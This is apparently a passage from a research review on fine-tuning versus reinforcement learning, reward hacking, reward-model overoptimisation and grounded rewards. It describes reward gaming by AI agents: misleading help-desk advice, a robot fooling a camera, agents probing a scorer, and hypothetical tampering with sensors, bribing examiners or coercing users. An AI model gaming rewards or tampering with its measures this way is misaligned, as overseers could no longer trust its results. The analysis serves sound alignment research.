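The evidence favoring reinforcement learning is stronger for retention of existing abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They varied the learning rate (the size of each update) and other settings, then compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and retaining old abilities. As reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task, scores on unrelated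 tests hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial forgetting.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, measured on the new task. Calculating it doesn't require the old tasks. In the language models, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

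On-policy training tends to keep this divergence small. Suppose a starting model answers a question with A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%, and both B and C are correct. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then works as follows:

1. The model samples answers, so B comes up four times as often as C.
2. The reward removes A from the answers to reinforce, leaving B and C in the ratio of four to one.
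3. Training moves the model towards this mixture, which is 80% B and 20% C.

Suppose an SFT data set comes from a writer who always chose C. Training on it moves the model towards choosing C 100% of the time. That policy and the 80–20 mixture are both always correct, but they differ in their KL divergence from the starting model. The mixture's is log 2 ≈ 0.69, the smallest possible for a policy that is always correct, and the all-C policy's is log 10 ≈ 2.30.

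Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, on single-step tasks with a reward of 0 or 1, policy gradient training converges to the fully successful policy closest to the starting policy, even without a KL penalty. The proof also assumes nearly exact fitting in each round and a family of policies with a mathematical structure that neural networks generally lack. It measures closeness by KL(π, π₀), where π is the trained policy and π₀ the starting one, but the best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀, π), although both predicted it well in a small test network.

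That network had learned to recognise clothing and to respond to a picture of a digit with any digit that matched it in being odd or even. Further training on digits alone made it forget the clothing. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, against 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. The researchers also calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT can therefore preserve old abilities if its examples keep the model close to its starting point, but someone has to find such examples, whereas on-policy sampling produces them automatically.

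### Fresh answers from the model itself

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it also penalises wrong answers. They tried an on-policy method that learned only from correct answers and an offline method that learned from both correct and incorrect ones. The on-policy method caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, and the offline method behaved like SFT.

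In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. For SFT, they trained the models on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
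|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for the Llama models trained to follow instructions. Models trained with a simpler algorithm that did not compare each answer with the group's average generally learned less but also forgot little.

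Training a model on its own answers can still make it forget other tasks if those answers are out of date. Chen and colleagues collected correct answers from the starting model and used them for SFT. After training on general knowledge this way, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 for GRPO, even though the argument above implies that these answers are an ideal target. One likely reason is that the data set held at most five answers per question, and repeated training can make those few answers far more probable than they were originally. When the researchers collected new answers at the start of each pass, Qwen models forgot little or nothing.

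These experiments also suggest a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation was 0.52, so KL divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. SFT on the larger model's answers sometimes moved a model further from its starting point than SFT on the model's own answers, but caused less forgetting.

Chen and colleagues offer a different account of how reinforcement learning protects old abilities. In a simulation, they represented the model's policy as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one near the new task. Training on examples took probability from the old curve to cover the new task, while the simulated version of reinforcement learning mostly moved the nearby curve. When the policy had only one curve, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than training on examples. With two curves, it also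 began to cause forgetting when the new task was far away. The protection therefore depends on the starting model already having some behaviour close to what the reward requires.

### Separating the learning rate from the source of the answers

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, question whether on-policy data is the cause. They studied distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for the next token. Either model can generate the text used for this comparison, so the researchers could vary which model generated it and keep everything else the same. They trained 1-billion-parameter Llama students on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, at two learning rates.

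They also varied the direction of the KL divergence used as the training loss. Forward KL mainly penalises a student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, while reverse KL mainly penalises it for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. Accuracy was between 71% and 73% in every condition with forward KL, but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL. Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. At the lower rate, average scores on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points, whether the student or the teacher wrote the text. At the higher rate, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. With forward KL, the lower rate avoided most of the forgetting with little loss of accuracy.

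This finding does not settle the earlier comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues tried SFT at several learning rates, and SFT's best trade-offs were still worse. Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate reduced forgetting in SFT on the model's own answers, but the model then fell short on the trained task, even with more passes over the data. A distilled student is trained on the teacher's probability for every possible token, whereas ordinary SFT uses only the chosen token. The extra information may be why small updates were enough. Neither arm of the distillation experiment used a reward, so it tests the effect of on-policy data, not of reinforcement learning as a whole.

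### Which differences survive the controls

The evidence does not support the broad claim that SFT memorises rather than generalises. SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on most of the tests when the examples had varied prompts and worked reasoning, or when both methods used the same number of answers. One experiment, by Piskorz and colleagues, still showed a smaller advantage for on-policy data. Student models trained on their own text did better on harder versions of the arithmetic task, whichever KL direction the researchers used, but later reinforcement learning did not reliably preserve this lead.

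Reinforcement learning kept its retention advantage over ordinary SFT when researchers removed the KL penalty or the negative examples, and when they tried several learning rates. The advantage shrank or disappeared when SFT used recent answers from the model itself or answers from a reward-trained copy. In distillation, on-policy data did not consistently protect against forgetting when learning rates were equal. The reward therefore seems to affect retention mainly through which answers it selects and how much the model changes as a result. The experiments mostly control one or two of these factors at a time and use models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the size of each effect in the largest models is unknown.

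Almost all the trained tasks have answers that a program can check, such as whether an equation equals 24. People can disagree about whether a joke is acceptable or a reply is too blunt, and the closest evidence on such judgments comes from side effects of training. Ren and colleagues found that SFT on long mathematical reasoning made models more willing to answer harmful requests. The model justified helping, for example by calling the request educational, in 67.3% of responses, compared with 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the long reasoning. The models had not been trained on harmful requests, so this result is about losing an existing norm rather than learning a disputed one.

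In the example with answers A, B and C, suppose raters in one town accept only B and raters in another accept only C. On-policy training then produces a model that always answers B for the first town and one that always answers C for the second, with KL divergences from the starting model of 0.92 and 2.30. The second change is larger only because the starting model gave C less often than B. If forgetting follows KL divergence here too, a model would lose more of its other abilities when adapting to the town whose customs its original data covered less, though none of these experiments tested that.

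## Why does a reward fall short of what its designer wanted?

Except in tasks such as the card game, a program can rarely check exactly what a designer wants, so designers reward something they can measure instead. The designer's aim, the reward, and the behaviour that earns the most reward can then all differ.

Suppose the company that runs the help desk wants its callers' equipment fixed. It can't inspect the equipment, so it gives the agent a reward of 1 whenever a caller doesn't ring back within a day. The agent can earn this reward by fixing the fault or by telling the caller to wait two days before ringing again. Telling callers to wait works even for faults that nobody can fix, so it may earn more reward than fixing equipment does.

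Researchers call the reward used in training the proxy. The true reward expresses the designer's aim as a number. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy in a way the designer did not want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) recounts two well-known cases. In a racing game, a boat circled to collect power-ups instead of following the track. A robot learning from human feedback was supposed to grasp an object, but it placed itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to do so. People wrote the boat's reward by hand, and the robot's was learned from human judgements, so both kinds of reward can fail.

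### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π. In a given environment and for a given set of policies, the two rewards are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′).

Take three policies with these returns:

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
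|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 |

Moving from A to B or C raises both returns. Moving from C to B raises the proxy return but lowers the true one, so the pair of rewards is hackable. An agent that maximises the proxy chooses B and gets a true return of 2, although C would have given 3. Training that started from A still doubled the true return.

If the proxy returns had been 1, 2 and 2, the pair would have been unhackable. This proxy would give B and C the same return, but it would never rank a worse policy above a better one. A designer might hope to write rewards that leave out detail only in this way.

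### Why an unhackable proxy is so rare

That hope fails once the agent can mix policies. In this example, policies A, B and C have true returns of 1, 2 and 3 and proxy returns of 1, 2 and 2. Policy D follows A in 40% of runs and C in the other 60%, so its true return is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 and its proxy return is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6. The proxy therefore ranks B above D, although D has the higher true return.

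If A scores 1 and C scores 2, B's proxy return must be 1.5 to rule out every such reversal. The proxy then ranks all mixtures as the true reward does. The other way to avoid reversals is to give every policy the same return, but then the agent can't learn anything from the reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that can choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the proxy's maximum, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness.

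With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, but small changes can make them hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A reward for the attic and bedroom alone is unhackable. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A reward that is equal for every room is unhackable if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because the kitchen is then worth more than the other two combined.

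By this standard, a reward for a narrow task can't safely stand in for everything people care about. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers should limit the available policies, limit how hard they optimise, or use methods that don't maximise a reward, such as imitation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals for limiting optimisation. Inverse reward design treats the written reward only as evidence of the designer's aim.

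Skalse and colleagues also call their definition "arguably too strict". Under this definition, a pair of reward functions is hackable if a dishwashing robot could earn a low proxy return by solving climate change, even though a robot is unlikely to discover how to do that while learning to wash dishes. A hackable reward may therefore never cause problems in practice.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition of a hackable proxy should include a threshold for the true reward. Its definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates formally, requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns a lower true return than the reference policy. Assuming the required correlation holds for the three policies above, the proxy is hackable if the reference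 policy is C but not if it is A. The definition fits language models well because developers already have a starting model and want to know whether training will make it worse.

### Whether more capable agents exploit rewards more

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how often such failures occur and whether they depend on the agent's ability. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed reward, varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured the true reward separately. Larger networks usually earned more of the flawed reward, but in five of the nine cases they earned less of the true reward.

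| Kind of error | Example from the traffic simulation | Rewards tested | Cases where true reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right goals with the wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| A different measure of the same goal | Average speed in place of commuting time | 4 | 3 |
| A measure taken in too small an area | Speed monitored only near a junction | 1 | 1 |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway, and the reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road. This kept the average speed high because the many cars already on the motorway kept moving fast, but the passengers in the stopped cars made no progress. The behaviour changed suddenly as networks grew, as it did in three other cases, so results from smaller networks gave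 little warning.

Hacking can occur even when the proxy rises and falls with the true reward. The two were strongly and positively correlated in most of the nine cases, and hacking still occurred in some of these. The motorway task was the exception, with a negative correlation. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector did poorly on at least one task, where it had less than a 60% chance of rating a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

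Whether a result counts as a failure sometimes depends on whose aim is treated as the true one. In the diabetes simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than was saved on emergency visits. This is a failure for a patient who has to choose the cheapest treatment, but a patient who can afford the insulin might call it a success.

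Capable agents can also try to learn how they are scored. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents that attacked outside computers during a July test seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked.

### How true quality rises and then falls

To measure the overoptimisation of reward models, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more judgements than people could affordably give, so they used a large reward model in place of the human labellers:

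1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters compared 100,000 pairs of answers.
2. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons.
3. They optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.
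4. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

As optimisation increased, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

α describes the early improvement and β the later damage. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n gain peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 answers per question. The gain falls to zero at d = 4, a KL divergence of 16, which is four times the value at the peak. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

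Gao and colleagues attribute most of this fall to answers unlike those in the comparisons. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the reward model could keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy would not produce the fall by itself. If the proxy is true quality plus normally distributed noise that varies as much as quality does, answers that score 2 points above average are on average 1 point above it in true quality, so choosing higher-scoring answers still improves quality, though by less than the scores rise.

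Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

The size of the language model made little difference, in contrast with Pan and colleagues' results. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence with 1.2 billion parameters as with 6 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. The results may differ because Pan and colleagues' larger networks found strategies that the smaller ones could not carry out, whereas both language models could already write long or evasive answers. Two model sizes are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

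The experiment also leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. A human labeller can prefer an answer that only looks right, as happened with the robot and its camera, and a reward model that predicted such labels perfectly would still be wrong.

### What newer experiments have changed

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true quality of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and prove that the average gain is at most

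σ √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the largest possible gain, and it risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. In the simplest case, p = 1, collecting 500 times as many comparisons (300,000 instead of 600) raises the useful KL divergence from about 7 to 13 and the largest possible gain by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

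Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, growth with the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, growth with log M explained 99.0%, and growth in proportion to M explained 57%. The results for this proxy hardly distinguish the two logarithmic rules, but those for the larger proxies favoured the square root. The team selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a new one, and used no human judges.

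In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked a learned reward against real outcomes. They trained a model to propose changes to how other language models are trained. Testing a proposal takes a full training run, so a second model predicted the result from records of 100 real runs, and its prediction served as the reward. At step 16 of training, the second model picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By step 128, with the same records, it was right 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

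In one case, the second model predicted a gain of 0.7 to 1.25 from a change to the training algorithm, but the measured result was −1.46. The model in training came to include this change in 79% of its proposals for that family of models, up from 30%. When the researchers instead periodically tested some of the current proposals and added the results to the records, the share fell to 8%, and ranking accuracy at step 128 was 61%.

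For the same number of real runs, testing the proposals with the highest predicted gains led to average improvements about 57% larger than testing a random selection. Training is about to reinforce those proposals, so errors in their predictions do the most damage.

### Which biases remain in reward models

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes padding, flattering agreement and invented reasoning as strategies that together widen the gap between proxy and true reward. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues looked for the biases behind such behaviour in five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a standard ranking.

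Answer length still distorted the scores, though not always in the expected direction. The oldest of the five reward models favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalised long correct answers so heavily that shorter wrong ones often scored higher. All five also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. An answer's position in a list also affected its score.

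Fein and colleagues reduced these three biases without retraining:

1. They collected pairs of answers that differed in one feature, such as whether the answer expressed doubt.
2. They averaged the reward model's internal activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction associated with the feature.
3. They removed the part of each activation that lay along this direction before the model calculated its score.

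At worst, average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. With the correction for length, accuracy in choosing the best of 64 answers to school mathematics questions rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The correction for position clearly helped only three of the five models.

The method did not work for reward models' tendency to agree with the user. Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model judged correctly when the user gave no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred it between 23.7% and 63.3% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also made them less likely to agree with users who were right, because the same activations carried both signals. The researchers couldn't remove a preference for the writing style of particular language models either. That preference was weak on average but accounted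 for roughly 4% to 16% of the variation in score rankings for some styles.

Fein and colleagues did not train language models on these rewards, so could not measure how much of each bias a trained model would acquire. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a legal reasoning model through training on a different flawed reward. The proxy reward rose, but accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. Answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and more legal jargon. A score for how lawyerly the answers looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

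### What an imitator copies instead

A model trained to imitate examples has no reward to exploit, but it reproduces the faults in those examples. Suppose help-desk staff told callers to wait two days in 10% of the logged calls. A model that fits the log closely will say this in about 10% of its calls. An agent rewarded for preventing a second call within a day may say it every time. A good reward could eliminate this advice, but a model trained only to imitate the log gets no signal that the advice is a fault.

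Filtering the examples by outcome could combine the advantages of both, but it gave mixed results when Lin, Wang and colleagues tried it with 300 records of real training runs. Fine-tuning on all the records made the average proposal worse for one class of language models and slightly better for another. Fine-tuning on only the changes that had worked gave the same pattern. A few hundred examples were apparently too few to teach what makes a change succeed.

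Examples can also contain the results of earlier reward hacking. In several of the experiments on generalisation, the best examples for supervised fine-tuning came from models already trained on reward. If such a model had learned to pad its answers, another model fine-tuned on those answers would learn to pad too, without receiving any reward for length.

Training on fixed data can also fall short of what the designer wanted if the method turns the data into a score. DPO, for example, maximises a reward implied by its stored comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also describes DPO and related methods. Quality, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human-written ones, rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point. A correction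 for length did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

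## Can the environment supply a reward free of human convention?

The flawed rewards described so far came from people, who either wrote the formula or supplied the judgements that a network learned from. Another approach is to let the agent act and then measure what happens. David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that future agents should learn mainly in this way. Silver worked on the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Their case has three premises:

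1. Judgement given in advance limits what an agent can discover. Suppose an expert rates a health assistant's advice before anyone has tried it. Advice that is better than the expert realises gets a low score, and training then discourages it.
2. Measured consequences don't impose this limit. If the reward depends on the user's resting heart rate some months later, good advice earns more whether or not an expert would have liked it.
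3. The world offers many such measures. Silver and Sutton list 23, including hunger, profit, exam results, likes, distance and energy consumption.

They call the expert's advance opinion "prejudgement" and a reward measured from consequences a "grounded reward". People can often judge answers they could not have produced, so the limit in the first premise applies only to answers whose merit the rater fails to recognise.

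One of their examples is AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people, generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The proving system accepts or rejects a given proof in the same way wherever it runs, whereas the profit or likes that a given action earns can differ from place to place.

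### Beliefs that an experiment can correct

Silver and Sutton also imagine agents trained on the reasoning of earlier periods. Such an agent might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits 5,000 years ago, God 1,000 years ago, Newton's mechanics 300 years ago and quantum mechanics 50 years ago. People moved from each explanation to the next by forming hypotheses and running experiments, which an agent that only copied their reasoning could not do.

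Suppose every engineer in a firm believes that alloy A is stronger than alloy B, but A breaks at 480 megapascals on average and B at 520. An agent rewarded by the engineers' opinions will recommend A as long as they believe this. An agent rewarded for measured strength will find the mistake, given enough tests. If test results for each alloy have a standard deviation of 40 megapascals, B looks stronger about 76% of the time after one test of each alloy and 99.8% of the time after sixteen.

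Suppose that 80% of the people in a town disapprove when an assistant bluntly tells a customer that they are wrong. The agent's estimate of this share has a standard error of 10 percentage points after 16 ratings and 1 point after 1,600. The agent then knows the town's opinion very precisely, but it has learned nothing about what people in other towns think or whether bluntness does any harm.

Experiments can still undermine a norm that rests on a factual belief. If the town disapproves of bluntness because people think it drives customers away, sales records could show that it doesn't. But the townspeople might keep disapproving, and an agent rewarded by their approval would go on being tactful.

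### Sorting the signals

One way to sort Silver and Sutton's signals is to ask whether each signal's value would change if the same physical events took place among people with different rules. The table applies this test to signals from their list and their other examples.

| What determines the number | Signals | What could change it in another community |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Energy consumption, distance, speed, tensile strength, carbon dioxide levels | Nothing, if the physical conditions are the same |
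| Institutions | Exam results, profit, income, sales, stocks | The syllabus, tax law, wages or prices |
| People's reactions | Likes, visits, reported satisfaction | What people enjoy, or what they think they should say |

Profit is a measured consequence of an action, but it depends on the law. A factory that dumps waste in a river makes more money where dumping is free than where the owner has to pay for the damage, even though the damage is the same.

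Some signals don't fit neatly into one row. A translation program's error rate depends on whose translation counts as correct. Hunger and pain are states of the body, but an agent usually has to rely on what people tell it about them, and people in some places play down pain. Even tensile strength can depend on human beliefs, because Silver and Sutton suggest taking it from a materials simulator, which people write. A mistaken belief about materials could then be built into the reward, and only a test on real metal would correct it.

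Silver and Sutton accept that a grounded reward may come from people, such as someone who eats a cake and says whether it was tasty. They consider this a better guide than an expert's opinion of the recipe. But what that person likes may still depend on where they grew up. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that people don't consult a fixed list of preferences when they say what they like. On this account, someone who thinks of themselves as a fan of rock music is completing a pattern from past experience, which the norms of their social groups have shaped. The paper offers a theory of how minds work and doesn't measure how much of a person's taste is social. If the theory is even partly right, asking people to judge something after they experience it avoids prejudgement, but their answers still reflect convention.

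Grounded rewards therefore differ from prejudgement mainly in timing, because they come after an action has had its effects. An engineer's guess about a beam prejudges a physical fact. A "like" on a published article is a consequence of publishing it, but it depends entirely on the readers. Silver and Sutton acknowledge in a footnote that experience and human data are not opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience. A dog that has learned to stay off the sofa has learned something true about one household, but the rule may be different next door.

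### What makes a norm local

A community has a norm about an action if its members regularly reward or punish people for doing it or for not doing it. The norm is local if another community, facing the same physical facts and material payoffs, could treat the action differently and go on doing so.

Driving on the left is a local norm, because every country needs its drivers to keep to the same side, but either side will do. Avoiding a poisoned well is not a local norm, because a community that rewarded people for drinking from it wouldn't last. *NormGym* (2026), a set of simulated communities for testing whether agents can learn norms, includes everyday norms that physical necessity does not dictate, such as what people wear on their heads, how far they stand from a stranger and which words they find impolite.

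*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) shows that fixed payoffs can narrow the range of norms without determining a single one. It analyses the game of chicken, in which two players each decide whether to stop or go and do badly if both go. Each player also sees one of two signals. With one set of payoffs, 12 of the 16 possible norms were rational to follow, though players earned most when everyone obeyed the signal.

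A difference between two communities does not prove that a norm is local. People in a desert may disapprove of long showers because water is scarce, and people beside a lake might disapprove too if their lake dried up. Agreement between communities doesn't prove that a norm isn't local, because every community an agent has met might share a custom that others could do without. The definition leaves open whether a local norm is good or bad, and whether an agent should follow it.

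### Three faults that need different repairs

When a reward produces bad behaviour, at least three things could be wrong:

- **The wrong measure.** The number is accurate, but it measures something other than what the designer wanted. The help-desk agent that told callers to wait two days had a reward of this kind.
- **Tampering.** The agent or someone else has interfered with the instrument, the records or the people giving the ratings, so the number no longer measures what it used to.
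- **A questionable norm.** The number accurately measures a community's approval, the designer wanted that approval, and the community approves of something that others have good reason to reject.

A designer can replace a wrong measure and protect an instrument from tampering, but neither fix corrects a questionable norm reflected in the reward. More accurate ratings only make the agent follow that norm more closely.

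Suppose a company with two offices rewards a hiring agent based on managers' ratings of employees. Only the managers in office A take two points off anyone who leaves at five o'clock.

| Employee | Quality of work | Leaves at five | Rating in office A | Rating in office B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | Yes | 6 | 8 |
| Q | 7 | No | 7 | 7 |

An agent in office A learns to hire people like Q. The ratings from that office would be the same whether P's work deserves 8 and the managers deduct two points, or P's work deserves 6 and they deduct nothing. Ratings from office B show that the offices differ, but not which one is neutral, since P's work might deserve 6 and office B might add two points for going home on time. To find out, the company needs evidence of quality that doesn't come from either office's managers.

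The ratings in office A are the wrong measure if the company wants good work, but the right one if it wants employees whom its managers will rate highly. The data are the same in both cases. In the second case, the remaining problem is a questionable norm. Comparing the proxy reward with the true reward could not reveal that problem because the two are identical, which also makes the reward unhackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. Tampering would be different again. For example, the agent might send managers flattering summaries of its hires just before they filled in the forms.

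Silver and Sutton suggest Spanish exam results as a reward for an agent that teaches Spanish. Exams help to measure knowledge, but the American Academy of Actuaries warns in *On Management and Measurement* that they can lead to teaching aimed only at the exam. If a student passes but can't hold a conversation, the exam was the wrong measure, whereas getting the exam paper in advance would be tampering.

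The exam may also contain a local norm. In Spain, people use *vosotros* to address a group of friends, while Latin Americans use *ustedes*. An examiner who insists on *vosotros* gives accurate marks for the Spanish of Spain. That is fine for a student moving to Madrid, but the exam is the wrong measure for one moving to Mexico City, even though there is nothing wrong with the norm itself.

Suppose an agent is rewarded for designing the cheapest bridge that passes a load test. How far a steel beam bends under a given load doesn't depend on local norms, but the pass mark can reflect them, because people have to decide how much safety is worth paying for. If one country requires a bridge to carry 1.5 times its expected load, the agent will design bridges that carry just over that. Those bridges will fail the test in a country that requires twice the expected load, even if the traffic and ground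 are the same.

Load tests can also have the other two faults. A reward set by physics protects the reading from local norms, but it can still measure the wrong thing. A test with a stationary load may miss damage from wind or years of traffic. An agent with access to the sensors could also alter their readings.

### A reward that the user can adjust

A single measured quantity would not make an agent useful for whatever a person happens to want, as Silver and Sutton recognise. They propose a reward that the user can guide, with optimisation at two levels. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of k measured signals:

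reward = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ.

For the request "improve my fitness", the reward might combine signals x, such as heart rate, sleep and steps, using weights w. At the lower level, the agent learns to maximize this reward. At the upper level, the system adjusts w so that the user gives better feedback on the results. Silver and Sutton suggest computing the reward with a neural network, which could combine the signals in more complicated ways. They hope a small amount of human feedback could then direct a large amount of learning from measurements.

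Even if physics determines all the signals, people's reactions determine how each one counts toward the reward. Suppose a user lives among people who admire thinness and is most satisfied when losing weight. The system will increase the reward for weight loss. For a user whose friends admire muscle, it might reward weight gain. The two agents would then give opposite advice, even though both users' scales are accurate.

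Silver and Sutton do not claim to remove convention from the reward. They want an agent that users can steer, and a user's customs are part of what the user wants. They also think people's distress could lead the system to change a harmful reward before it did too much damage, though they say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". This correction requires that someone is distressed and that the system counts their distress. It may work well when a wrong measure annoys the user, but it is less likely to work against a norm the user is comfortable with, especially if the people the norm harms have no way to give feedback.

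### Learning a norm without caring about it

Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give reinforcement learning agents the goals their designers intend, raises a different objection in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful agents will probably learn from experience, but he expects them to learn what people's norms are without becoming motivated to follow them.

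Byrnes gives the example of a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. An observer can learn that people who queue get ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds, but these facts give the observer a reason to queue only if the observer already wants ice cream. Byrnes argues that most people react differently because they have an innate drive to fit in, which is stronger when they admire the person they are watching. An agent without that drive would obey a norm only when doing so benefited it, even if obedience had benefited it in 95% of the situations it had met.

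Byrnes exempts today's language models from much of this argument because pretraining gives them human habits directly, without requiring any prior motivation. His objection applies most clearly to agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reward. Silver's new company is trying to build such an agent. Its investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the system is to discover all its knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining.

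Byrnes then looks for ways to exploit the proposed rewards. A fitness agent could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, and a Spanish tutor could bribe the examiner. If user feedback were part of the reward, a sufficiently powerful agent could force the user to give good feedback. He does not think the upper level of optimisation would help. If every reward the system can build from 100 signals leads a powerful agent to behave dangerously, choosing better among them does not remove the danger. He says that the proposal is vague and that he may have misread it.

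Most of these examples involve tampering or a wrong measure, but the queue example bears more directly on local norms. An agent that tells the truth only because its town punishes lying will start lying when nobody can check. Not caring about the norms themselves does have one advantage, because an agent that shuns an unpopular family only for the town's reward will stop when it moves somewhere that doesn't reward it. Someone who had taken both norms to heart might keep shunning the family as well as telling the truth.

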